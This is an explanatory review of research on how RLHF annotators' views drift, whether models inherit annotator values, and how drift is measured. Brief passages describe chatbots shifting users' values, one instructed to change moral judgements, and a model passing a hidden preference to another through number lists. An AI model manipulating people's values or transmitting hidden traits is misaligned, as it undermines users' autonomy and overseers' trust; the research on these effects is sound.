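A discussion can affect people who weren't part of it. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked crowd workers to rate how toxic 50 online comments were and how similar the words in 50 pairs were. Workers marked a range on the scale instead of a single point. A wide range meant a worker was unsure, and ranges that didn't overlap meant workers disagreed.

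Other workers then discussed the items in groups of two or three and proposed guidelines to prevent similar disagreements. Chen and Zhang added the guidelines to the instructions and gave them to new annotators. On the 10% of items with the most disagreement, disagreement fell by 11.2% for toxicity and 22.2% for word similarity. Across all items, the guidelines made no significant difference, and average disagreement rose slightly.

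The fall in disagreement was measured on only five of the 50 items, chosen for their unusually high disagreement, so regression to the mean may explain some of it. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because disagreement didn't fall significantly when other annotators rated the same items with extra context instead of guidelines.

One of the new guidelines reads, "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." People would disagree about whether a vicious remark about immigration policy is toxic or ordinary politics, but a handful of crowd workers settled the question in a chat, and every later annotator had to follow their decision. Chen and Zhang measured how far apart the ratings were, not whether the guidelines moved them up or down the scale. A guideline could therefore reduce disagreement by moving everyone's ratings towards the view of the few people who wrote it.

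### Training people to fit the formula

RLHF depends on a formula for how people choose, but people don't always choose that way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing people's choices to fit the formula, rather than looking for a better formula as researchers usually do.

Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose between pairs of short routes. Under one formula, people favour the route that earns more points along the way, and under another, the route closer to the best possible play. The formulas can predict different choices, for instance when one route collects a coin but leaves the vehicle further from its destination.

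The researchers trained ten people to follow each formula and left another ten untrained. Each trained group's choices fitted its formula better than the untrained group's did. A reward learned from the group trained on best play led to near-perfect driving more often, but training on points earned gave comparatively poor results. In a follow-up, participants trained in one game and made their choices in another. Only the effect of training on the points formula carried over, perhaps because the other formula was more tiring to apply.

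Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences. They can say this about the game because they had assigned the points, but answers about assisted dying have no assigned points. If a trainer tells annotators to favour whichever answer shows more respect for the patient's choice, the annotators may learn a way of filling in the form or adopt a value, and their clicks would be the same in either case.

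For now, the method matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks than for chatbots, because the formulas are mostly the same when people judge a single answer. But annotators may adjust their choices without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their responses would shape an AI system sometimes went against their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

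### Showing annotators a tally

A developer could also show annotators how others had voted, to prompt them to reconsider. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 2,159 people. Each participant read two dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one dilemma, the writer hadn't told their partner that they were a millionaire. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw a summary of Reddit users' verdicts without any arguments, and then answered again. The control group did an unrelated task instead of seeing the summary.

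| What participants saw | Judgement weakened | Judgement strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side sounded | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How many people were on each side | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

A judgement weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident, and strengthened if they kept their verdict and became more confident. The last column leaves out people who had already given the highest confidence rating, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

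When people saw only a tally of the verdicts, 27.3% of judgements weakened among those in the minority, compared with 7.9% among those in the majority. People in the majority were also more likely to become more confident. A tally could therefore push a group further in the direction it already leans, even without discussion.

Suppose 100 annotators split 70–30 in favour of answer A, respond to a tally at these rates, and switch sides whenever their judgement weakens. About eight of the 30 would move to A and five or six of the 70 would move to B, raising A's share to about 73%. If training at β = 0.1 follows the formula, the assistant's odds of giving A would become 3.7 times higher. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because some annotators may only lose confidence, without changing which answer they pick.

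A running tally would be riskier because the first few votes could influence everyone who came later. Chen, Shin and colleagues avoided Reddit's vote totals partly because users there tend to vote for the verdict that is already winning.

Adding information about certainty helped the minority only a little. Minority members weakened about as often when their side was more certain (18.1%) as when it was less certain (20.3%). But majority members weakened more often when the minority was more certain (11.7%) than when it wasn't (4.0%).

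People may be harder to sway on assisted dying than on the dilemmas in this study. The researchers left out distressing topics such as death, race and sex, and most of their dilemmas had divided Reddit users fairly closely. They also measured only immediate reactions to strangers' opinions. A tally from colleagues or an employer might influence people more.

A developer who wants to know what annotators think independently should record their answers before showing them a tally, as the experimenters did.

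### Ten minutes with a chatbot

The systems that annotators rate could also influence them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took questions from Meta's forum on chatbots and three other American deliberative polls, and had people discuss them with an AI model instead of with one another. Each of the 4,088 participants talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A quarter of the participants were a control group and talked about travel.

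After conversations of about ten minutes, participants' answers had moved by an average of 1.30 points on a 0–10 scale for questions about chatbots, and 0.94 points for questions on topics such as tax and climate policy. These averages count movement in either direction and include people's ordinary inconsistency between two surveys. Average opinion on each question tended to move the same way as it had in the deliberative polls, which wasn't true of the control group.

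Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' influence was broadly beneficial, but they acknowledge that a model may change people's minds in a different way from deliberation. Deliberation and the AI conversations also had different effects on how far apart people were. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but not after the AI conversations. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, although that rise wasn't clearly larger than the control group's.

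Half the topics were about how chatbots should behave, which is what annotators judge. A conversation with a chatbot can apparently change someone's idea of what a good chatbot does. The six models had very similar effects, so rotating annotators between models might not cancel out the influence.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found that people who talked to an AI shifted towards personal goals, such as success, and away from social ones, such as caring for others, even when the AI was told not to recommend anything. They had 200 Americans write advice for people facing dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Three-quarters of the participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed passage written by AI. On a six-point questionnaire scale, those who had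 talked to an AI shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the others. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which didn't involve AI.

The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people spent five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgements. The effect was still present two weeks later, while neutral chats had no effect.

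An AI also seems to influence people more when it gives reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people in Russia judged dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Some first heard six actors on a video call, most of whom gave the same unusual answer before the participant's turn. Others heard recordings in a robotic voice that they believed was an AI. The researchers report that people conformed about as much to an AI that gave a sentence or two of reasoning as to the actors, and less to one that gave only answers.

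That comparison is shaky. Each group had only about 40 people, too few to show that the two influences are equally strong. The measure of conformity is also confusing. The researchers describe it as closeness to the answers of people who faced no pressure, yet the actors and the AI were supposed to contradict those answers.

A clearer result came from comparing participants' spoken answers with those they gave privately on forms. Among people who had faced the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% among those who heard the AI give reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI with reasons changed people's minds. But the figure was even lower, at 0.8%, for the AI that gave no reasons and had less influence, so the match between spoken and private answers may only mean that people felt no need to pretend in front of a machine. The actors' results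 suggest that in consensus meetings, two annotators may agree aloud on a label that neither would have chosen alone.

### Reading model answers all day

None of these experiments followed annotators at work, and the job differs from them in ways that could make the influence weaker or stronger. Many annotators read answers without having a conversation. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the comparison group also read AI text, so the results show the added effect of conversation, not the effect of reading. Annotators who compare answers see two at a time, and the arguments in one may offset those in the other. That won't help if both answers make the same assumption, as two secular replies to a grieving person do.

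The shift in values faded by the next task, but an annotator's next task is usually to judge another AI answer. Small effects could build up over months, or annotators could stop noticing what they read. They might also become harder to persuade, since they are paid to look for faults. Most of the raters Bansal interviewed said they avoided using language models or blocked AI summaries in their search results, because they knew how companies made these tools.

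Some annotators may hand the whole judgement to an AI. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report on the people who train OpenAI's models, under a headline that they "cheated with AI". A developer that pays for a person's opinion of two answers may then unknowingly receive another model's opinion.

If AI systems do influence annotators, each new model will learn partly from opinions that earlier models helped to form. Comparing annotators with the public might not reveal this, because the public uses the same assistants and its views could be shifting in the same direction. Researchers could test for this influence better by surveying new annotators before they start and again several months later, along with similar people who applied for the job but were doing other work. If the two groups began with similar views on questions such as assisted dying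 and later differed, the job would be the most likely cause.

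## Do trained models carry the values of their annotators?

If rating answers all day changes what annotators think about assisted dying, this affects users only if those views reach the assistant. The most direct test is to train the same model on different people's judgements and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

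### Same pool of answers, different raters

An uncensored language model wrote answers to questions involving gender, and was sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Each participant rated five answers, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

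Men were less likely than women to call an answer toxic. Ali and colleagues put the difference at 18% in odds, so if half of women would call an answer toxic, roughly 45% of men would. By the same conversion, if half of liberals found an answer emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would, and if half of White participants did, about 59% of Black participants would. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

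The researchers then used DPO to train seven small models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and marked each as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). On average, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

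Changing the raters changed the models, but the results for emotional awareness are odd. Conservatives and Black participants were more likely to call an answer emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Perhaps these raters approved of answers that other people would have rejected, and the models learned a lower standard. Or GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect a view of emotional awareness closer to that of liberal and White raters. The scores matched those of two human experts about 85% of the time on 50 answers, but the researchers didn't ask conservative or Black participants to judge the models trained on their own ratings.

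Chance may also explain some of the differences. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings for emotional awareness, which would cover less than half of the pool. Unless the researchers matched the answers, the models in the ethnic comparison learned mostly from ratings of different answers. Training seven models doesn't solve this, because all seven learned from the same ratings. The researchers didn't split one group in half at random and train models on each half, which would have shown how much models can differ by chance.

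### Rating scales, majority votes and training methods

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters the same and changed how they used the ratings. The table compares the two kinds of change, and in every row the first option produced the less toxic or more emotionally aware models.

| What the researchers changed | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | 0.035 |
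| Five-point scale instead of two-point | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity | 0.203 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
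| DPO instead of GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement-learning method in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average.

Every technical choice in the table affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did, but the choice of training method affected emotional awareness only slightly more than whether the raters were liberal or conservative.

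Some of the technical differences may come from the amount of data. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of answers, so the models trained on unanimous ratings had very little data. The two-point version also had less data, because the researchers made it by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones.

Averaging and majority voting both leave one label per answer, but averaging, which keeps some information from every rater, reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for majority voting. The amount of data therefore doesn't explain why majority voting did so badly. With about three raters and five options, there is often no most common rating, and the researchers broke such ties at random. That may be why majority voting did barely better than using a single rater, which reduced toxicity by 0.146.

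Replacing an all-male annotator pool with an all-female one is also a bigger change than most developers would make. If the effect is proportional to the share of women, raising that share from half to three-quarters would lower toxicity by about 0.009.

### Do opinions come along with neutral conversations?

Training on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on the models' emotional awareness, and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness had no detectable effect on the models' toxicity. This suggests that models mostly learn annotators' judgements about the quality being rated, rather than the annotators' wider outlook.

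A stricter test is whether people's ratings of everyday conversations can pass on their political opinions to a model. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that something similar can happen between AI models. A model trained on lists of numbers generated by another model could pick up that model's preference for owls. But this worked only when both had the same starting model, a condition that human annotators can't meet.

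Researchers tried this test with data from PRISM, using only the conversations in which participants could choose any topic. They collected about 600 pairs of answers from each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico) and used DPO to train a copy of a very small language model on each country's choices. They then compared the four models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

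No model matched its own country's opinions reliably better than other countries' opinions. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, even the two trained on Chilean and Mexican choices. The clearest differences between the models were in punctuation and vocabulary. The American-trained model used more colons and the British-trained one more question marks, but a classifier using 22 stylistic features could tell the two apart only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

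The experiment can't rule out a weak effect, because six hundred comparisons are few and a larger model might pick up patterns that such a small one misses. But the Chilean-trained model resembled American and British opinion, which suggests that much of what it expressed came from an earlier stage of training.

### Stances learned from example answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four open models through the two stages that usually come after pretraining on large amounts of text. A model first learns to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then trains on preference data. At regular intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

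Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the training examples. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, reaching about its highest level within the first tenth of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, neutrality hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. Each dataset leaned the same way as the change it produced, with 72% of the sampled WildChat answers neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones supportive.

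Older AI models, not annotators, wrote the answers in both datasets. A developer who uses these examples therefore copies the older models' stances, including whatever those models' annotators contributed. The people who judged GPT-3.5's answers may still have some influence over models whose developers never hired them.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two widely used preference datasets, Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and UltraFeedback, in which an AI supplied the ratings. They call the further changes minimal. That's reasonable for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points with UltraFeedback. But one training method raised support for climate action by 27 points, more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

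The researchers suspected that preference training usually has little effect because the two answers in a pair tend to take the same stance and differ in length or tone. To test this, they had another model write opposing answers to 9,453 prompts, labelled the supportive answer as preferred each time, and trained on these pairs instead.

The effect depended heavily on the training method. DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point, raised it by 15. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used in RLHF, didn't raise it. When the researchers reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration.

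Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, and they found larger shifts with a smaller β. This may not be the whole explanation, because PPO raised support for immigration by 11 points with UltraFeedback, whose answers differed much less in stance. The methods might rank differently in another set-up. Still, the experiment shows that a clear and unanimous preference among annotators can have almost no effect on a model's stance.

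### "Love" or "Freedom"

Earlier training can also affect the reward model, because it usually starts as a copy of a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of language model influences which answers the reward model scores highly.

Researchers examined ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Words about individual achievement, such as "success", ranked higher in the Llama-based models, and words about relationships, such as "friends", in the Gemma-based ones. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, and their top answers were versions of "Freedom" for the Llama-based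 model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

The researchers found the same contrast in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves assigned to these words. It was already present in the versions that had only been pretrained.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially seemed to take around 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are each about a tenth of that size.

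One-word answers are a narrow test. A reward model's preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may have little to do with how it scores two paragraphs about assisted dying. But the preference still complicates using a reward model to find out what annotators wanted, because some of the model's preferences may come from the underlying language model.

### What is left for annotators to explain?

Nobody has worked out what share of a model's values comes from pretraining, example answers or annotators, and there may be no single correct division because the stages affect one another. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, DPO had more effect when the preference labels agreed with the stance a model had already learned. Annotators also have more influence when the answers they compare take different stances, as A and B do on assisted dying.

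Training on human ratings at all can also have a much larger effect than choosing one group of annotators over another. In the study by Ali and colleagues, training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by about 0.24, roughly seven times the difference between the men's and women's models. Men and women evidently agreed about most of what made an answer toxic. Training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the difference between the liberals' and conservatives' models was more than half that size. The identity of the annotators may therefore matter little for toxicity but a good deal for subtler qualities, although two measures from one study can't establish a general rule.

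People can also influence a model by writing example answers. OpenAI's contractors both wrote answers for InstructGPT and ranked its outputs. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence that fine-tuning on such answers is similarly important for safety in Google's Gemini models. If the same is true of other models, a developer worried about political lean should check who wrote the example answers, in many cases another AI, before checking who compared the outputs.

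### Surveys of finished models

Outsiders can't run these experiments on commercial assistants, so they usually study the opinions that finished models express. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, compared language models' answers to American opinion poll questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed from the groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left.

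Companies have long since replaced those models, and users rarely give an assistant a multiple-choice poll. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) studied writing tasks instead, shortly before Sweden's election in September 2026. They combined 107 political proposals with 77 kinds of request, such as an essay or a social media post, and wrote three versions of each request, one neutral, one in favour of the proposal and one against it. Six models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish. Another AI model classified each text's stance, and the researchers hadn't yet finished checking its classifications against human judgements.

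When the wording was neutral, GPT wrote balanced text in at least half of its responses on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on 9, and more often argued only in favour. When users asked for one side, all six models usually complied.

Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the neutrally worded responses with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. For Grok, the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates were almost tied.

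Even the small lead for the Social Democrats may partly come from the scoring. The researchers scored each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no zero, and gave neutral text a score of 0. A model that wrote only neutral text would therefore score closest to whichever party had the mildest positions, whether left or right.

Models also tend to agree with whatever proposal they are given. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although Bruinsma and colleagues point out that these proposals are politically opposed. Grok's answers were more consistent, at −0.46 on a third gender and +1.92 on repeal. It also gave more conservative answers than the others to several questions about migration and crime.

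Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). She notes that Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, has said he wants the model to be closer to his own political views. The company could have pursued that aim by hiring different annotators or by changing the example answers, the pretraining text or the written instructions. The Swedish texts alone can't show which it did.

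The apparent lean also depends on the country used for comparison. Bruinsma and colleagues report that in IssueBench, a similar American study by Röttger and colleagues (2026), every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the results differ because Sweden is generally further to the left, so an answer that looks left-wing in the United States may look moderate in Sweden.

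The American results don't show that the annotators were Democrats. The same reasoning applied to the Swedish results would lead to the absurd conclusion that companies in the United States, France and China had all hired Swedish Social Democrats. It sounds more plausible in the American case only because some of the annotators might have been Democrats.

Even if a company published its annotators' politics and they matched the model's perfectly, that wouldn't prove that the annotators caused the model's political lean, because the pretraining text or the company's guidelines might lean the same way. To find out, the company would have to retrain the model with different annotators and keep everything else the same, as Ali and colleagues did with small models. No company appears to have published such a test of a commercial assistant.

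## How can drift be measured?

Retraining a model on different people's judgements shows how much the choice of annotators affects the model, but not whether the model has drifted. To measure drift, researchers have to choose a reference point, which could be what the designers want, what experts judge to be right, what a population thinks when first asked, or what it thinks after hearing the arguments.

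### Drift from what?

In this invented example, 70% of annotators prefer answer A, the neutral one about assisted dying.

| Reference point | Share preferring A | Annotators' drift |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' guidelines | 100% | −30 points |
| Panel of medical ethicists | 50% | +20 points |
| Public when first asked | 60% | +10 points |
| Public after a deliberative poll | 70% | none |

Depending on the reference point, the same clicks lean too far towards A, not far enough, or not at all. In real data, the DICES crowd often disagreed with Google's safety experts. That disagreement is drift if the experts are the reference point, but not if the aim was to find out what ordinary people consider unsafe. Coyne's three accounts of what annotators are for can guide the choice of reference point.

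Considered opinion is the hardest reference point to establish, because nobody can observe what people would think with unlimited time and information. A deliberative poll can approximate it, but it has to poll people other than the annotators under study. Otherwise, any shift that discussion caused among the annotators would count as an improvement by definition.

The reference group should also do the same task as the annotators. A poll on whether assisted dying should be legal isn't comparable with a choice between two AI responses, because someone who supports legalisation may still want a neutral assistant.

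### Six annotators before and after a discussion

Six annotators privately rate how far they agree that an assistant should take the patient's side, from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral. Their ratings are 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. They talk it over and privately rate their agreement again. Their new ratings, in the same order, are 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9.

Their average rises from 6.5 to 7.83. To tell whether a group has polarised, a researcher needs to know which way it leaned at the start:

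P = s × (m₂ − m₁)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the group's averages before and after, and s is +1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below. A positive P means the group polarised. For these six annotators, P is 1.33. *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion* (Souma, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) used this index in an experiment with 128 Japanese students, who discussed where to dispose of soil removed after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

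The discussion may not account for all of the 1.33 shift. The annotators might have read a moving news story that week, or thought harder the second time. If a similar panel answers twice without a discussion and its average rises by 0.3, the net shift is about 1.03 (1.33 − 0.3).

The annotators' ratings also became more alike. Their variance fell by 48%, from 1.1 to 0.57. Variance here is the sum of squared distances from the average, divided by one less than the number of annotators.

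Before the discussion, 2 of the 15 possible pairs of annotators gave the same rating, and afterwards 4 did. A developer who tracked only agreement would see this as an improvement, whether the discussion had moved the average rating towards the public's or away from it. If the public's average is 6.5, the discussion created a drift of 1.33 points, but if it's 7.83, the discussion removed a drift of that size. Chance-corrected coefficients have the same limitation. Krippendorff's alpha, for example, depends only on differences between ratings, so adding a point to everyone's rating of every item wouldn't change it.

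### Did anyone change places?

The average and the variance don't show whether individuals changed places. For that, Goyal and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that everyone kept their place in the order, and −1 means that the order reversed completely. τ does not measure any movement that the whole group shares.

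Ties are a problem on an 11-point scale. Goyal and colleagues break them by adding a small random number to each person's rating, using the same number before and after. Two people who tie both times count as keeping their order. If they tie only once, for example because they settle on the same rating, whether they appear to have changed places depends on the random numbers. Four of the 15 pairs in the example tie only once, so τ could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1, with an average of 0.73, although no annotator overtook another.

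Another measure, mean reversion, shows whether people who started high tended to fall relative to those who started low:

MR = −correlation(first rating, change in rating)

In the example, MR is 0.74. Goyal and colleagues call this measure "stance softening", but nobody in the example softened their stance. The figure is positive because two of the lower raters rose by two points and everyone else rose by one.

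If people picked numbers at random in both surveys, MR would still be high, at about 0.71 (1/√2), because someone who happened to pick 9 the first time would probably pick something lower the second. Researchers should therefore subtract the control group's MR. In Meta's forums, the typical excess over the control group was only 0.019 in 2022 and 0.048 in 2023.

### A shift that comes from the scale

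A group's average rating can become more extreme even if its average opinion doesn't. Three annotators might hold views that would be 6, 8 and 13 on an unlimited scale, an average of 9. On a scale that stops at 10, they would answer 6, 8 and 10, an average of 8. If they then converge on 9, their average rating rises by a point, although the average of their views is still 9.

Turner (2021), in *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization*, argues that many classic findings of group polarisation may be false detections caused by the limits of the rating scale. When opinions are widely spread, more people hold views beyond the end of the scale and are recorded at its end, which keeps the recorded average nearer the middle. Discussion narrows the spread, and the recorded average then moves further in the direction the group already leaned. This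 looks like group polarisation even if the group's average opinion has not changed.

One of Turner's cases is the experiment in which French students' recorded approval of President de Gaulle rose. Turner showed that this rise could occur if the spread of opinions shrank while the average stayed the same. This doesn't show that the students' average opinion did stay the same. Turner used a search procedure to find spreads that would produce a false result, and describes the resulting error rates as a worst case.

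Researchers can guard against the problem by using a scale wide enough that few people reach the end, and by reporting how many do. None of the six annotators answered 10 either time, so the end of the scale can't explain their shift.

### One camp or two?

None of these measures shows whether annotators have split into camps. For that, *Are we chasing ghosts?* uses an index called normalised distance from unimodality (nDFU), which looks for a second peak in a chart of the ratings. Starting from the tallest bar and moving outward in either direction, the bars should keep getting shorter if there is only one camp. The index is

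nDFU = largest rise from one bar to the next / height of the tallest bar

If 40% of annotators choose 1 on a five-point scale, 10% choose 2, nobody chooses 3, 10% choose 4 and 40% choose 5, the largest rise is 30 percentage points, from 4 to 5. Dividing that by the largest share, 40%, gives an nDFU of 0.75. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025), which compares such measures, explains that the index can't exceed 0.5 without this division.

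For the six annotators, nDFU is zero before and after the discussion, because their ratings form a single cluster throughout. So a group can polarise strongly in the social psychologists' sense without changing this index. The index also ignores how far apart the clusters are. It is 1 whether half the annotators choose 4 and half choose 6, or half choose 0 and half choose 10. The variance distinguishes these two cases, so it makes sense to report both measures.

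The index needs more annotators than most projects have. It is undefined with only two per item, and *Are we chasing ghosts?* finds that about 20 per item are enough for reasonably reliable estimates and that adding more helps little.

The paper tests whether a known group, such as women, accounts for a split by comparing nDFU within that group with its average in random groups of the same size. In one simulated example, nDFU is 0.62 for everyone but 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, which suggests that the split is partly between the sexes. The published formula for the paper's summary score gives a negative number when a group is less divided than random groups are, but according to the accompanying explanation the number should be positive, so the sign needs checking before the score is used.

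### How far is a model from a population?

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes the problem for models in general terms. Each question has a distribution of people's answers and a distribution of the model's answers, and drift is some distance between the two. The choice of distance matters when the answers are ordered, as the table shows with invented figures.

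| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model 1 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages. It is 0.2 for both models, since each has 20% of its answers in the wrong place. But Model 1 has only turned some strong support into ordinary support, while Model 2 has turned it into strong opposition. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account:

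W = Σ |F_model(k) − F_public(k)|

F(k) is the share of answers at option k or earlier, and the sum runs over every option except the last. W is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where shifting all the answers by one option counts as 1. W is 0.2 for Model 1 and 0.6 for Model 2. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses both distances for this reason.

Many researchers convert W into a score between 0 and 1, following Santurkar and colleagues. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) computes the score by averaging 1 − W/(N − 1) over all questions, where N is the number of options. Model 1 scores 0.93 and Model 2 scores 0.80. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applies a version of this score to reward models and replaces W with a different distance when the options have no natural order.

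None of these distances has a direction. Two models can be equally far from the public on opposite sides, so a researcher should also report which way each model's average differs from the public's.

The human figures also need care. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, weights survey responses by demographic group so that the reference better represents the whole public. Small groups make the reference unreliable. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses answers on a scale from 1 to 10, notes that 15 respondents give a much less stable picture than 350. It draws 1,000 random resamples of the human answers, recalculates the distance each time and reports the range containing the middle 95% of results.

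The distance itself is also biased upward, and that range doesn't remove the bias. W can't be negative, so random sampling error usually makes it positive even when a model matches the population perfectly. One remedy is to split the human sample in half and measure the distance between the halves. If the model is no further from the public than the halves are from each other, it hasn't detectably drifted.

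What researchers measure also depends on how they question the model. In one method from *Emulate or Estimate?*, the model predicts what percentage of a group would choose each answer. This tests how well the model predicts people's opinions, and an assistant could predict exactly how Americans divide on assisted dying and still give the same answer every time someone asks it the question directly.

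Bhatia and colleagues use "value drift" in a different sense, for changes in a model's stances during training. Their drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. Their drift time is the fraction of training needed for that probability to approach its highest or lowest point. The reference point is the same model earlier in training. If 80% of a population's answers were neutral and training raised a model's neutral share from 40% to 78%, the drift magnitude would be 38 points, but the model would have moved closer to the population.

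A short drift time also means little when the magnitude is small. If a stance hardly moves, it may already be close to its highest value at the first checkpoint, so the change will look fast.

### What has the reward model learned to reward?

A reward model outputs only scores, so researchers need other ways to find out what it rewards. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) propose two, which they tested on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project. They used two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both models had been trained on the same other data, and one had also been trained on these comparisons.

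Their first measure, feature imprint, estimates how much a reward model's score depends on particular qualities of the text. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer for 19 features. Two were qualities that the training was meant to encourage, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were qualities that the model might learn to reward by accident, such as eloquence. The researchers then fitted the equation

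r = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₁₉f₁₉ + error

Here r is the score, α is a separate constant for each prompt, and each f is 1 if the text has the corresponding feature and 0 if it doesn't. The imprint of a feature is its β, the number of points it adds when the other labelled features stay the same. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model trained without Anthropic's comparisons and 2.09 in the one trained with them. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. Scores from each model spanned about 14 or 15 points.

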